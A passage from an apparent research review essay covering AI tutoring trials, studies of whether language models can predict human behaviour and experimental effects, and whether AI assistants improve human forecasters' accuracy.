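The last column comes closest to measuring learning, because pupils answered that question without help. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so there may be no real difference. The first column again shows how much help can inflate a result. Chatting with either kind of tutor beat a hint by more than 25 points on the question under discussion, but by only 4.5 to 10 points on the next topic.

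Human tutors read every message LearnLM drafted before the pupil saw it, and could edit or replace it. They left 74.4% unchanged and found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Pace was their most common reason for stepping in, accounting for 44.3% of the edits. LearnLM would keep drafting requests to explain an answer after the pupil had understood it and wanted to leave. One tutor said that students often got frustrated and lost interest in the question, so she overrode the draft.

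So the humans supplied part of the learner model by judging when a pupil had had enough. Eedi supplied another part by including an explanation of the misconception behind the pupil's wrong answer in LearnLM's instructions. The trial shows that a model can teach well when someone else diagnoses the misconception and a person checks the tone. It didn't test how well the same model would teach if it had to diagnose the misconception itself, which is often the hard part, as the previous section described.

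### A classroom trial in Sierra Leone

The largest classroom effect comes from *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial by the LearnLM team and Fab AI with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot, in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. The others had their usual lessons. On an independent test, pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488).

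In these lessons, teachers set the objectives, wrote the opening prompts and led a discussion afterwards, and pupils worked with Gemini in pairs. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the chatbot, the teaching, the tablets or computers, the pair work and the pupils' enthusiasm. Pupils in some classes reportedly rushed to get to the lesson. When two pupils share a chat, it is hard to work out from their messages which of them has understood, so adaptation to the individual is unlikely to explain much of the gain.

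Pupils who were already good at maths gained more. The effect was 0.195 SD larger for each additional SD in a pupil's initial score. We would hope that a tutor that taught each pupil at the right level would help weaker pupils more, though the LearnLM team suspects that low motivation and difficulty with reading and with the devices held them back.

### Few studies connect the learner model to learning

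Adak and colleagues audited 88 studies of tutoring with language models to see which parts of the tutoring process each included. A teaching policy here means an explicit method for deciding what kind of help to give, such as when to hint and when to explain.

| What the study includes | Studies out of 88 |
|---|---|
| An explicit teaching policy | 62 |
| A measured outcome for the learner or the task | 34 |
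| A learner model | 20 |
| Teaching that depends on the learner model | 14 |
| All four | 9 |

Of the 20 studies that built an explicit learner model, 14 used it to choose what the tutor did next, and six did not. The larger gap is that most studies have no such model, and most measure no outcome beyond the quality of the teaching. Of the 88 studies, 77 rated the tutor's teaching in some way, but these ratings don't measure what students learned.

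Even the nine studies with all four parts don't necessarily show that the learner model helped. Adak and colleagues counted these studies whether or not anyone had tested what each part contributed. The outcome could also be success at a task, which Bastani's trial shows is a poor measure of learning.

### The same tutor with two sequences of problems

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came much closer to testing the learner model itself in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. They ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools in 2025. All students had the same lectures, the same bank of 40 problems for each of the ten modules, and the same GPT-4o-based chatbot, which was instructed not to give answers away. For a randomly chosen half of the students, the problems in each module went from easy to hard in a fixed order. For the other half,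 an algorithm estimated what each student could do and used that estimate to choose the difficulty of each problem from four levels.

Chung and colleagues counted how many attempts each student made at a program. A language model read the successive versions of the code and left out those that changed only spacing, typos or the like. Knowledge tracing from right and wrong answers would not have worked here. Students usually got a program wrong the first time, often because of a typo, and had to keep trying until it was right, so almost every first answer would have counted as wrong and every final answer as right.

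The algorithm keeps a list of possible learners, each with a starting level, a learning speed and a ceiling. Each one implies an expected number of attempts on the next problem, which we can call λ. The probability that such a learner needs *n* attempts follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts:

P(*n* attempts) = e^(−λ) × λⁿ / *n*!

Suppose a student is equally likely to be a fast learner, who needs two attempts on average, or a slow one, who needs four. The student submits five versions, but three only tidy the layout. If the algorithm counted all five, the formula would give 0.036 for the fast learner and 0.156 for the slow one. The probability that the student is fast would fall from 0.50 to 0.19, so tidying the code would make the student look slow. If the algorithm counts only the two real attempts, the figures are 0.271 and 0.147, and the probability rises to 0.65.

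To choose the next problem, the algorithm simulates many sequences of difficulty levels, finds the one with the best predicted performance, and gives the student the first problem in that sequence. After the student solves it, the algorithm updates the probabilities and plans again. Its initial estimate of a student comes from a survey, the student's work in earlier modules (including how they talked to the chatbot), and data from an earlier pilot.

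At the end of the course, the students took a written exam in person, without devices. Those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher (p < 0.05), with a standard error of 0.067 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.28 SD. The benefit was 0.215 SD for students new to programming and almost zero for those with experience. Chung and colleagues equate the overall effect with six to nine months of schooling. I would put little weight on that conversion because it compares an exam on one course with yearly progress on much broader tests.

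The students were also unusually willing. They had all volunteered and could use the certificate in college applications, according to The Hechinger Report. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, excluding those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or did not follow the standard programme. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Was it the match to the student?

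The two groups solved almost the same number of problems, but students in the adaptive group spent more time and made more attempts. They also asked the chatbot for explanations more often and for answers less often. In a statistical analysis, the extra time or attempts accounted for nearly all of the effect. If that is right, the learner model helped by setting problems that kept students working. But Chung and colleagues did not assign effort at random, and they caution that something else may have raised both effort and exam scores.

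The adaptive group also got harder problems on average, so a fixed sequence of harder problems might have worked just as well, without any estimate of what each student knew. Chung and colleagues looked for signs of this in their pilot, where they had assigned difficulty at random, and found no significant overall effect of difficulty. But the analysis included only 28 students, and the estimate was positive and very uncertain, so it can't rule this explanation out.

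A different comparison group would show whether matching difficulty to each student helps. Researchers could pair each student in the adaptive group with another student who gets the same difficulty levels in the same order. If the algorithm gives Mei two easy problems, then a hard one, then a medium one, her partner Jun gets the same four levels however well or badly he is doing. Only the adaptive group's levels depend on each student's own progress, so if that group learns more, the match to the student is the reason.

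The trial had only two groups. A third group could show whether the more elaborate learner model is worth using, by pairing the same planning algorithm with raw counts of attempts instead of the language model's reading of the code. Chung and colleagues made comparisons of this sort in simulations.

The same idea works for a tutor that adapts what it says. Researchers could give the tutor either the student's own profile or that of another student at a similar overall level, keep everything else the same, and test the students later without help. If students learn as much with the other student's profile, then their own profile isn't helping them learn, however accurate it is. Chung's trial doesn't test this, because its algorithm changed the problems and not the chatbot's instructions. Its researchers separately varied the chatbot's teaching style at random, which made no meaningful difference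 to exam scores.

Such trials need to be large. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 1,400 students to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 SD, and the effect of the match alone is probably smaller than that of the whole adaptive system. Most tutoring studies are far too small. Chung and colleagues cite a review in which about 89% of comparisons had fewer than 100 students in each group.

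### Does the learning last, and does it transfer?

Most of the tests came soon after the tutoring. StudentBench tested people straight after their session. Data collection in the Sierra Leone trial ended on 10 December 2025, five days after the last lessons, according to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry. The exam in Taipei covered modules from months earlier, so it measured some retention, but there was no later test.

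Oreopoulos and colleagues ran a trial with more than 6,000 middle school pupils in Tennessee. In one maths lesson, pupils practised on a platform with videos and worked solutions. Half also had an AI tutor that gave hints and talked them through their mistakes. Separately, the researchers required half the pupils to get three questions in a row right before moving on. A week later, everyone took a short test on the topic they had practised and one they had not.

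The rule about three correct answers in a row raised the share of pupils who achieved this on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points among those without the AI tutor. It made no detectable difference a week later. This is a problem for learner models because they treat a run of correct answers as evidence of mastery. Bayesian knowledge tracing, one such model, also makes no allowance for forgetting.

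The AI tutor slowed pupils down, but they recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. Among pupils who had to reach the streak, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher a week later on the first type of question they had practised. This gain was close to the effect of the practice itself, but only marginally significant. It did not carry over to the matching question from the other topic, where there was essentially no difference. The UK trial found better results on a new topic, but each topic in Eedi's sequences builds directly on the last, which makes transfer easier.

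*AI Cosmos* (2026) followed students for longer and compared three tutors that used the same model: a plain chatbot, the chatbot with instructions to act as a teacher, and a purpose-built system called AI Cosmos. Right after the lessons, students who used AI Cosmos did better than those who used the plain chatbot, while the instructions to act as a teacher made no detectable difference. Among the students who returned four weeks later, scores were above their starting level by 18.9 percentage points with AI Cosmos, 16.8 with the chatbot told to act as a teacher, and 14.7 with the plain chatbot. These students had kept much of what they learned, but there were too few of them to tell whether the advantage of AI Cosmos had lasted.

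## How well can AI predict what people will do?

The Taipei trial took five months and about a thousand students to find that an adaptive sequence of problems raised exam scores by 0.15 SD. If a model could forecast such a result from a description of the trial, researchers could better choose which trials to run, and schools that will never run one would have more than a guess. That forecast would be for the average student. Researchers can also use a model to predict how much people's responses will vary, or how a particular person will respond, and it may succeed at one of these three tasks and fail at the others.

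### Averages, spreads and individuals

Suppose a charity sends the same letter to four people, and two models predict what each will give.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Average | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gifts | $0 | $0 | $20 | $20 | $10 | $10 |
| Model A | $9 | $11 | $9 | $11 | $10 | $1 |
| Model B | $20 | $20 | $0 | $0 | $10 | $10 |

Both models get the average gift exactly right, which is all the charity needs to plan its budget. Model A gets the spread wrong because it predicts that everyone will give about $10, and nobody does. A charity that relied on it might suggest a gift of $10, which suits none of the four people. Model B gets the spread right but is wrong by $20 about every person, and a charity that relied on it would send its only fundraiser to visit Ana and Ben.

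A wrong spread can also distort the size of an effect. Suppose that adding a photograph to the letter raises every gift by $2. Among the real donors, that effect is 0.2 SD. Model A may predict the same $2 rise, but because its spread is $1, the effect comes out as 2 SD, ten times too large.

### Forecasting the average effect

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, totaling 119,330 people. They had GPT-4 simulate how such people would respond to the material in each experiment, then calculated the effects by comparing the simulated answers between groups. The predictions correlated strongly with the 469 real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts.

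GPT-4's training data could have included some of the results. But the correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before the data's cutoff date, so memorization is unlikely to be the main explanation.

A high correlation doesn't mean the predicted effects are the right size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. GPT-4's errors were partly of this kind. Steve Bickley, of the Australian university QUT, notes in a commentary that its predicted effects were around twice as big as the real ones. A campaign could use such predictions to choose between messages, but the chosen message would achieve less than predicted. He also notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone. In a second collection of 15 megastudies, with 606 effects, the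 correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked models to predict the size of experimental effects directly, without simulating people. The models had no internet access and worked from the plans that economists often register before they run an experiment. One question was how much a set of pricing treatments would change the probability that a visitor to a shop buys something. Vivalt scored each model only on papers that first became public after the model's knowledge cutoff.

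For GPT-6 Astra, that left 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for a simple benchmark that predicts the average effect in the other papers. Its mean error was 0.098 SD, compared with 0.122 SD for the benchmark. Even the benchmark does fairly well because many of the real effects were small.

Vivalt also asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results, close to the target. The ranges from GPT-5.1, the oldest model, contained only 65.3%, so they were too narrow. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so decision-makers can use the width of a range to help judge how much to trust a forecast.

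A cutoff date doesn't rule out leaks, because researchers present results at seminars before they publish. Vivalt searched for such disclosures and asked the models to report any results they recalled. They recalled none from the papers in the study but did recall some from papers that Vivalt had excluded because of earlier disclosure, so this check can detect leaks. The models still beat the benchmark after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those they had forecast best.

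The sample probably favours the models. Only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions that Vivalt drew from the plans could be matched to a suitable result and passed the quality checks, and well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast. The models were also compared with simple rules, not with experts forecasting the same studies. It is therefore unclear how much a government with good advisers would gain from these forecasts, though a government without such advisers would probably gain something.

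### Simulated people are too alike

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave 11 language models the tasks that people had done in nine experiments on business decisions. In one, people decide how much stock to order before they know the demand. They order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one, and nearly all the models did the same. The best model, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, reproduced the human effects in seven of the nine experiments.

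The researchers then compared all the answers using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the model's answers would have to change to match the human ones, regardless of who gave which answer. In the charity example, it is $9 for Model A and zero for Model B. All 11 models differed substantially from people. For Llama 3.3 70B, one of the stronger models, a mismatch in spread accounted for more than 70% of the distance in four of the experiments. People's orders for the high-profit product varied widely, while the models' orders clustered on a few values. This matters because a supplier has to be ready for unusually large orders as well as average ones.

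When a model explained its reasoning before answering, its average answer often moved closer to the human average, but the spread of its answers came little closer to the human spread. Models that justified repeating the same decision round after round tended to match people worst. *Beyond Averages* (2026), which used unpublished data from a 2010 experiment on consumer choice, also found that explicit reasoning can worsen the match with the full range of human answers.

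Those 11 models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) introduces Chiron, which was trained, like Centaur, on records of human behaviour. On experiments kept out of its training, Chiron's predicted effects were off by an average of 0.224 SD, compared with 0.798 SD for the model it was adapted from and 1.254 to 3.895 SD for three frontier models. The frontier models' large errors arise in the same way as Model A's. In one study, they gave identical answers within each experimental condition, so there was no spread to measure an effect against.

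The exaggeration also makes almost every intervention look effective. Among 53 comparisons, the four models without Chiron's training each correctly identified only two to five cases in which people had shown no significant effect, while Chiron identified 14. Chiron missed more of the real effects, but it would be the better choice for a researcher who wants to avoid spending money on a useless intervention.

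Vivalt's much smaller errors also came from frontier models, and the difference in method may explain part of the gap. Where possible, Vivalt asked for effects in their original units, such as percentage points, and converted them using the spread among real people, so the models didn't have to simulate that spread. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments differ, but it suggests that a user who wants an average effect should ask for it directly.

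Simulating an opinion poll requires predicting how much people's answers vary, as well as the average answer. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. We would expect both errors from a model that gives each person the typical answer for their group.

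### Predicting one finance chief's answer

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) tested whether a model could predict particular people's survey answers. A quarterly survey by Duke University and the Federal Reserve asks chief financial officers to rate their optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. The researchers had GPT-5.4 play the executive behind each of 6,075 answers given between 2002 and 2025. The model received a profile of the executive's company and any earlier answers the executive had given, and it could search the web.

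The individual answers have never been public, so the model could not have memorised them. However, its training data could have included how the economy later turned out, and the only safeguard was an instruction to ignore anything after the survey date. Its forecasts for early 2020 showed no sign of using later information about the pandemic, which is reassuring, but this check covers only one quarter.

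The forecasts explained 10% of the variation in optimism among people answering for the first time, 33% among those with one to three earlier answers, and 49% among those with more than three. These groups contain different people, so Graham and colleagues repeated the forecasts for a fixed set of 3,594 answers and changed only what the model received.

| Information supplied | Variation explained |
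|---|---|
| Company profile, web search, or both | about 10% |
| The person's earlier answers | 31% |
| Earlier answers and company profile | 36% |
| All three | 38% |

Binz and colleagues found that demographic details barely help a model predict someone's choices, and a detailed company profile doesn't seem to help much either. The forecasts added information beyond the executive's previous answer, and they partly tracked when an executive was more or less optimistic than usual. This suggests that past answers help for reasons beyond people repeating themselves, the explanation critics suspected with Centaur.

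Earlier answers also made the simulated executives less alike. Within a quarter, forecasts for executives with earlier answers varied 90% as much as the real answers, compared with 26% for first-time respondents. This extra variation improves a simulated survey, but it improves a prediction about one person only if the available information supports it. A forecaster who knows only the average gift should predict $10 for each of the four donors, much as Model A does. By this standard, the forecasts for the executives varied too much. When two forecasts differed by ten points, the real answers differed by about seven among executives with more than three earlier answers, and by less than four among first-time respondents.

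The method worked about as well for optimism about the executive's own company but explained only 7% of the variation in expected revenue growth. It predicts what executives will say, which may differ from what they will do with their companies' money.

A digital twin is a model of a specific person, and its accuracy can be misleading. If 70% of people give the same answer to a question, a model that gives this answer for everyone is right 70% of the time without using any information about individuals. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites an accuracy of about 0.72 for twins based on long surveys of 2,058 Americans, or 0.88 relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. Dividing the first figure by the second puts that consistency at about 0.82. These figures don't show how much of the twins' accuracy comes from information about the individual.

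*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested how well models predict people's personality scores from text those people had written. Average errors were often low, but in many cases the predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes another study in which digital twins failed to replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

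### Does it help to spell out beliefs and goals?

*Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) requires a model to state what people believe or want before predicting what they will do, which none of these earlier methods did. It builds on world models, programs that represent a scene and predict how it will change. In one example, Alice has hidden a gift in the closet, and Bob is looking for it in the living room. Alice then points him towards the kitchen. A model that tracks only objects has no basis for predicting this, but it makes sense if Alice wants to keep the surprise and knows that Bob hasn't worked out where the gift is.

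Their system, MENTIS, needs no extra training. It has a language model work through a fixed series of steps:

1. Describe the scene, including what each person believes, wants and feels.
2. Work out what the person whose action it has to predict can see, hear and know.
3. Split each possible action into what the person physically does and what they mean by it.
4. Predict how each action would change both the physical situation and people's minds.
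5. Score the results for physical plausibility, consistency with the person's beliefs and goals, and social appropriateness.

A simple program then picks the action with the highest score. Fei and Zhao tested eight language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 448 short scenes, each with six possible next actions. The table shows average F1 scores, which here should be close to the percentage of right answers.

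| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Choosing without seeing the story | 31.3 |
| Answering directly | 63.3 |
| Reasoning in writing first | 74.6 |
| Most common answer from six rounds of reasoning | 77.9 |
| MENTIS without mental states | 75.8 |
| MENTIS without the physical scene | 71.4 |
| Full MENTIS | 87.9 |
| People | 98.5 |

Removing mental states lowered every model's score and reduced the average by 12.1 points. MENTIS helped most in scenes about relations between people, where it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 66.5 to 92.9, compared with a rise from 74.0 to 88.0 in scenes about objects and resources. Making mental states explicit seems to improve prediction, including for recent models.

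The true benefit may be smaller than 12.1 points. Without the physical scene, MENTIS did worse than ordinary written reasoning, which suggests that removing any part disrupts the later steps that depend on it. A cleaner test would add only a description of mental states to ordinary reasoning. The scenes are invented, and people agree almost perfectly on what the character will do. Real people in the same situation often do different things, and the test doesn't measure how well AI predicts that variation.

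Fei and Zhao also replaced the outputs of individual steps with correct ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, correct predictions of what each action would change raised the score by 3.5 points, while a correct description of the current scene raised it by 2.8. Describing what people think now is apparently a little easier than predicting what an action will lead them to think next. Difficulty with such predictions could be a problem for any system that has to choose what to say to someone.

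### A model of minds, or of past studies?

MENTIS shows that writing down mental states can help a system, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 or GPT-6 Astra relied on mental states when forecasting experiments. A model trained on thousands of studies might have learned, for example, that reminders usually raise attendance slightly and that leaflets rarely change habits. It could make decent forecasts from such patterns without modeling what any participant thinks. Beating Vivalt's benchmark rules out only the simplest version of this explanation, that the model predicts the same average for every study.

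Language models can also predict the results of experiments that don't involve minds. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how much a proposed change to a machine-learning program would alter its score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its predictions shared 49% of their variation with the real results. A general ability to predict experiments may therefore account for part of the models' success with human subjects.

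One of the nine business experiments requires people to infer what others know. Participants decide whether to buy a product of unknown quality, and the delivery time depends on how many earlier customers bought it. If some of those customers know the quality, a long wait suggests that the product is good, since they probably liked it, and a short wait suggests that it is bad.

None of the 11 models showed both effects. When informed customers might be present, GPT-4's purchases at a one-week wait fell from 100% to about 12%, as the theory predicts, but it treated longer waits only as a drawback. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen's purchases at a three-week wait rose from 1% to 51%, but it almost always bought when the wait was short. Testing only one of these effects would have made one of the models appear to understand what other customers know.

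A model may also rely too much on mental states. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports that attitudes and behaviour were only weakly related in real people but more strongly related in simulated data, especially when the prompt called for inference. Many people, for example, agree that human activity is changing the climate but do little about it. A simulation in which people always act on their beliefs is therefore a poor guide to what a campaign will achieve.

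*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) argues that a model must represent beliefs and desires to answer causal questions. This seems too strong as a claim about prediction. What effect an intervention will have is a causal question, and Vivalt's models forecast such effects without explicit variables for people's beliefs. The models may represent beliefs internally, but nobody has shown that their forecasts depend on this.

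The argument is more convincing for cases where predictions based on past studies would be wrong. Suppose a government sends a leaflet about a tax credit to two groups, one of which already knows about the credit. A forecaster who relies on the usual effect of leaflets will predict the same small rise in claims for both groups, while one who considers what people know will predict almost no change in the informed group. Vivalt's questions already include effects on subgroups, so researchers could look for similar pairs of groups in registered trials and check whether the models predict different effects for the two groups.

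## Do AI assistants make human forecasters more accurate?

The models in the previous section made their forecasts alone. People can also use an AI as an assistant and make the final forecast themselves, for example when a manager estimates the chance that a supplier will deliver on time. Whether the assistant improves their accuracy depends partly on how accurate the person and the AI are separately, so researchers need a score that can measure both.

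### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually answer a yes-or-no question with a probability. The most common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 90% chance of rain scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it rains and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it stays dry. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats as the score of an unskilled forecaster.

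Suppose it rains on only 70% of the days when a forecaster says 90%. Her average score on those days is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time, so her overconfidence cancels the whole benefit of what she knows about the weather. If she had said 70% instead, she would have scored 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, the best score possible from giving the same number on all those days.

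Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, since someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated too. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the aim is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. For yes-or-no questions, sharper means closer to 0% or 100%.

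### AI against the best human forecasters

Superforecasters are people who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with AI systems on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Some of the benchmark's questions are about data such as share prices and economic statistics. Others, called market questions, come from platforms where people bet on events or estimate how likely events are.

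In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample (lower is better). Models had already overtaken the public, whose median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters still led by 0.017. By July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

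The superforecasters in this comparison last answered questions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty between their questions and the newer ones. It warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human baseline stays fixed while the AI systems keep improving. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

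On market questions, a system can also do well by staying close to the market price. Cassi's system compares its forecast with the price and reconsiders if the two differ a lot. This check improved an earlier version's score by almost 0.01. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, calculated that 442 ForecastBench entrants scored worse than the market price they were given, and that none clearly beat it.

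In a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, people and AI systems answer the same new questions, so the human baseline isn't frozen. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The best AI systems are therefore about as accurate as the best people on questions of this kind, and more accurate than the public.

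When AI was the weaker forecaster, an assistant was useful if it made people more accurate than they were alone. Now most people would probably do better to adopt a good system's forecast unchanged, so assisting them improves accuracy only if they and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone.

People are most likely to add something where AI is weak or lacks information. A manager may know things about her own company that no AI can look up. Alexander (2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*) also points to conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Decision-makers often need this kind of forecast. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.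 However, the previous section showed that models can forecast the effects of experiments fairly well. Human help also doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, since according to Alexander, both AI systems and top human forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

### An overconfident assistant that still helped

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, ran an experiment in November 2023, when models were much weaker forecasters. They registered their analyses in advance and had 991 people forecast six figures for the following month, such as the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the exchange rate of the rouble. Each person had to use one of three chatbots, chosen at random:

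- a superforecasting assistant, GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to follow good practice, such as starting from how often similar events have happened
- an overconfident assistant, the same model with instructions to be too sure of itself and neglect such base rates
- for the control group, an older and weaker model with instructions not to give forecasts

The answers were numbers, so the researchers measured each answer's distance from the true figure instead of using the Brier score. They scaled these distances to make the questions comparable. The last column leaves out a question about Bitcoin.

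| Chatbot | Average error, six questions | Average error, five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Superforecasting assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Overconfident assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Across all six questions, the superforecasting assistant reduced forecasters' average error by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%, a difference that was not significant. This was surprising because the overconfident assistant's own forecasts were further from the truth on every question.

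The Bitcoin question explains part of the result. Participants had to forecast the network's hash rate, a very large number that measures computing power, and some may have entered the price of a bitcoin instead. Users of the overconfident assistant gave much higher answers, which were closer to the truth. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the planned one.

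Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that even a bad forecaster helped because discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think more carefully. The results for individual questions suggest a simpler explanation, that people with little idea of a figure benefit from any answer of roughly the right size. The overconfident assistant's forecast for the number of commercial flights in operation was 46% too high, yet its users had an average error of 0.03, compared with 0.39 in the control group. For migrants, its forecast was almost six times the true number, and its users did hardly better than the control group (0.68 against 0.71). For the rouble, whose current value anyone can look up, its forecast was 70% too high and its users did slightly worse than the control group.

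Less skilled forecasters did not benefit more than skilled ones. The control group also used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show that having an assistant is better than having none.

### People with AI can do worse than the AI

Later studies are less encouraging, but their designs are weaker. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved. But everyone forecast the same stock, so the result depends heavily on how its price moved. If it had risen much further, the ChatGPT group's forecasts might have been more accurate.

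A pilot study by Ming (2026), *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, compared people using AI with AI alone. In teams of three, 77 people answered questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. Some teams worked without AI, and the rest could use one of four language models. Ming then grouped the AI users by how they had worked. The table gives average Brier scores.

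| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| With AI, mostly adopting its answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| With AI, using it to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| With AI, reasoning back and forth | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

As a group, the AI users had an average error of about 0.136, only slightly better than people without AI and more than twice the error of the models alone. Those who used AI to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time, perhaps because they became more certain of wrong answers.

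The people who reasoned back and forth beat all four models. Ming writes that they matched or exceeded the market, but their average was slightly worse than the market's. There were only nine of them, and they might have forecast well anyway. Ming also doesn't report whether teams were randomly assigned to use AI.

Among AI users, people who scored higher on perspective-taking, the tendency to consider other people's points of view, made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32). General reasoning ability made no detectable difference. Ming concludes that perspective-taking helps people collaborate with AI. But it was even more closely related to accuracy among people without AI (about −0.45), so it may help with forecasting in general rather than with using AI.

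Another 30 people used a model that asked questions and refused to give answers. Of these, 30% reasoned back and forth, compared with 21% of the other AI users. Those who would probably have copied an answer did about as well as people without AI. Users rated this model about 1 or 2 out of 10, which would make it hard to sell.

Combining a person's forecast with an AI's afterwards doesn't reliably help either. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) combined the best human's ranking of new ventures with the best model's. The combined ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the real outcomes, lower than the model's ranking alone. But adding a weaker forecast to a stronger one can improve accuracy if the weaker forecaster has different information or makes different mistakes. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) was less accurate than the market consensus, but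 combining the two was more accurate than the consensus alone.

### What a model of the forecaster could add

Schoenegger's AI assistants had no information about the forecaster except what came up in the chat. An assistant with an explicit user model could keep track of what evidence a forecaster has considered and how accurate her earlier forecasts were, and use this to give more specific help.

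Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a factory will open on time, based on the company's announcements. A generic assistant might list ten considerations, nine of which she already knows. An assistant that kept track of her evidence could mention only the tenth, that the factory still has no operating permit.

The assistant could also use her record to check whether she tends to be too confident. If events she calls 90% likely happen only 70% of the time, lowering those forecasts to 70% would improve her average score on them from 0.25 to 0.21, as in the rain example. Warning everyone about overconfidence would not work as well, because it would make underconfident people's forecasts worse. However, the assistant would need dozens of her past forecasts with known outcomes to detect anything but a large error.

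Double counting is harder for a forecaster to notice without a record of her evidence. Suppose she thinks a candidate has an even chance of winning, then reads an article about a poll that should triple the odds, to 3 to 1, or 75%. A second, independent poll of the same strength would raise them to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the second article she reads is about the same poll, she should stay at 75%. She can also double count by treating the assistant's agreement as new evidence. Its agreement is little reason for more confidence if it has read the same articles, and it can warn her about this only if it knows what she has read.

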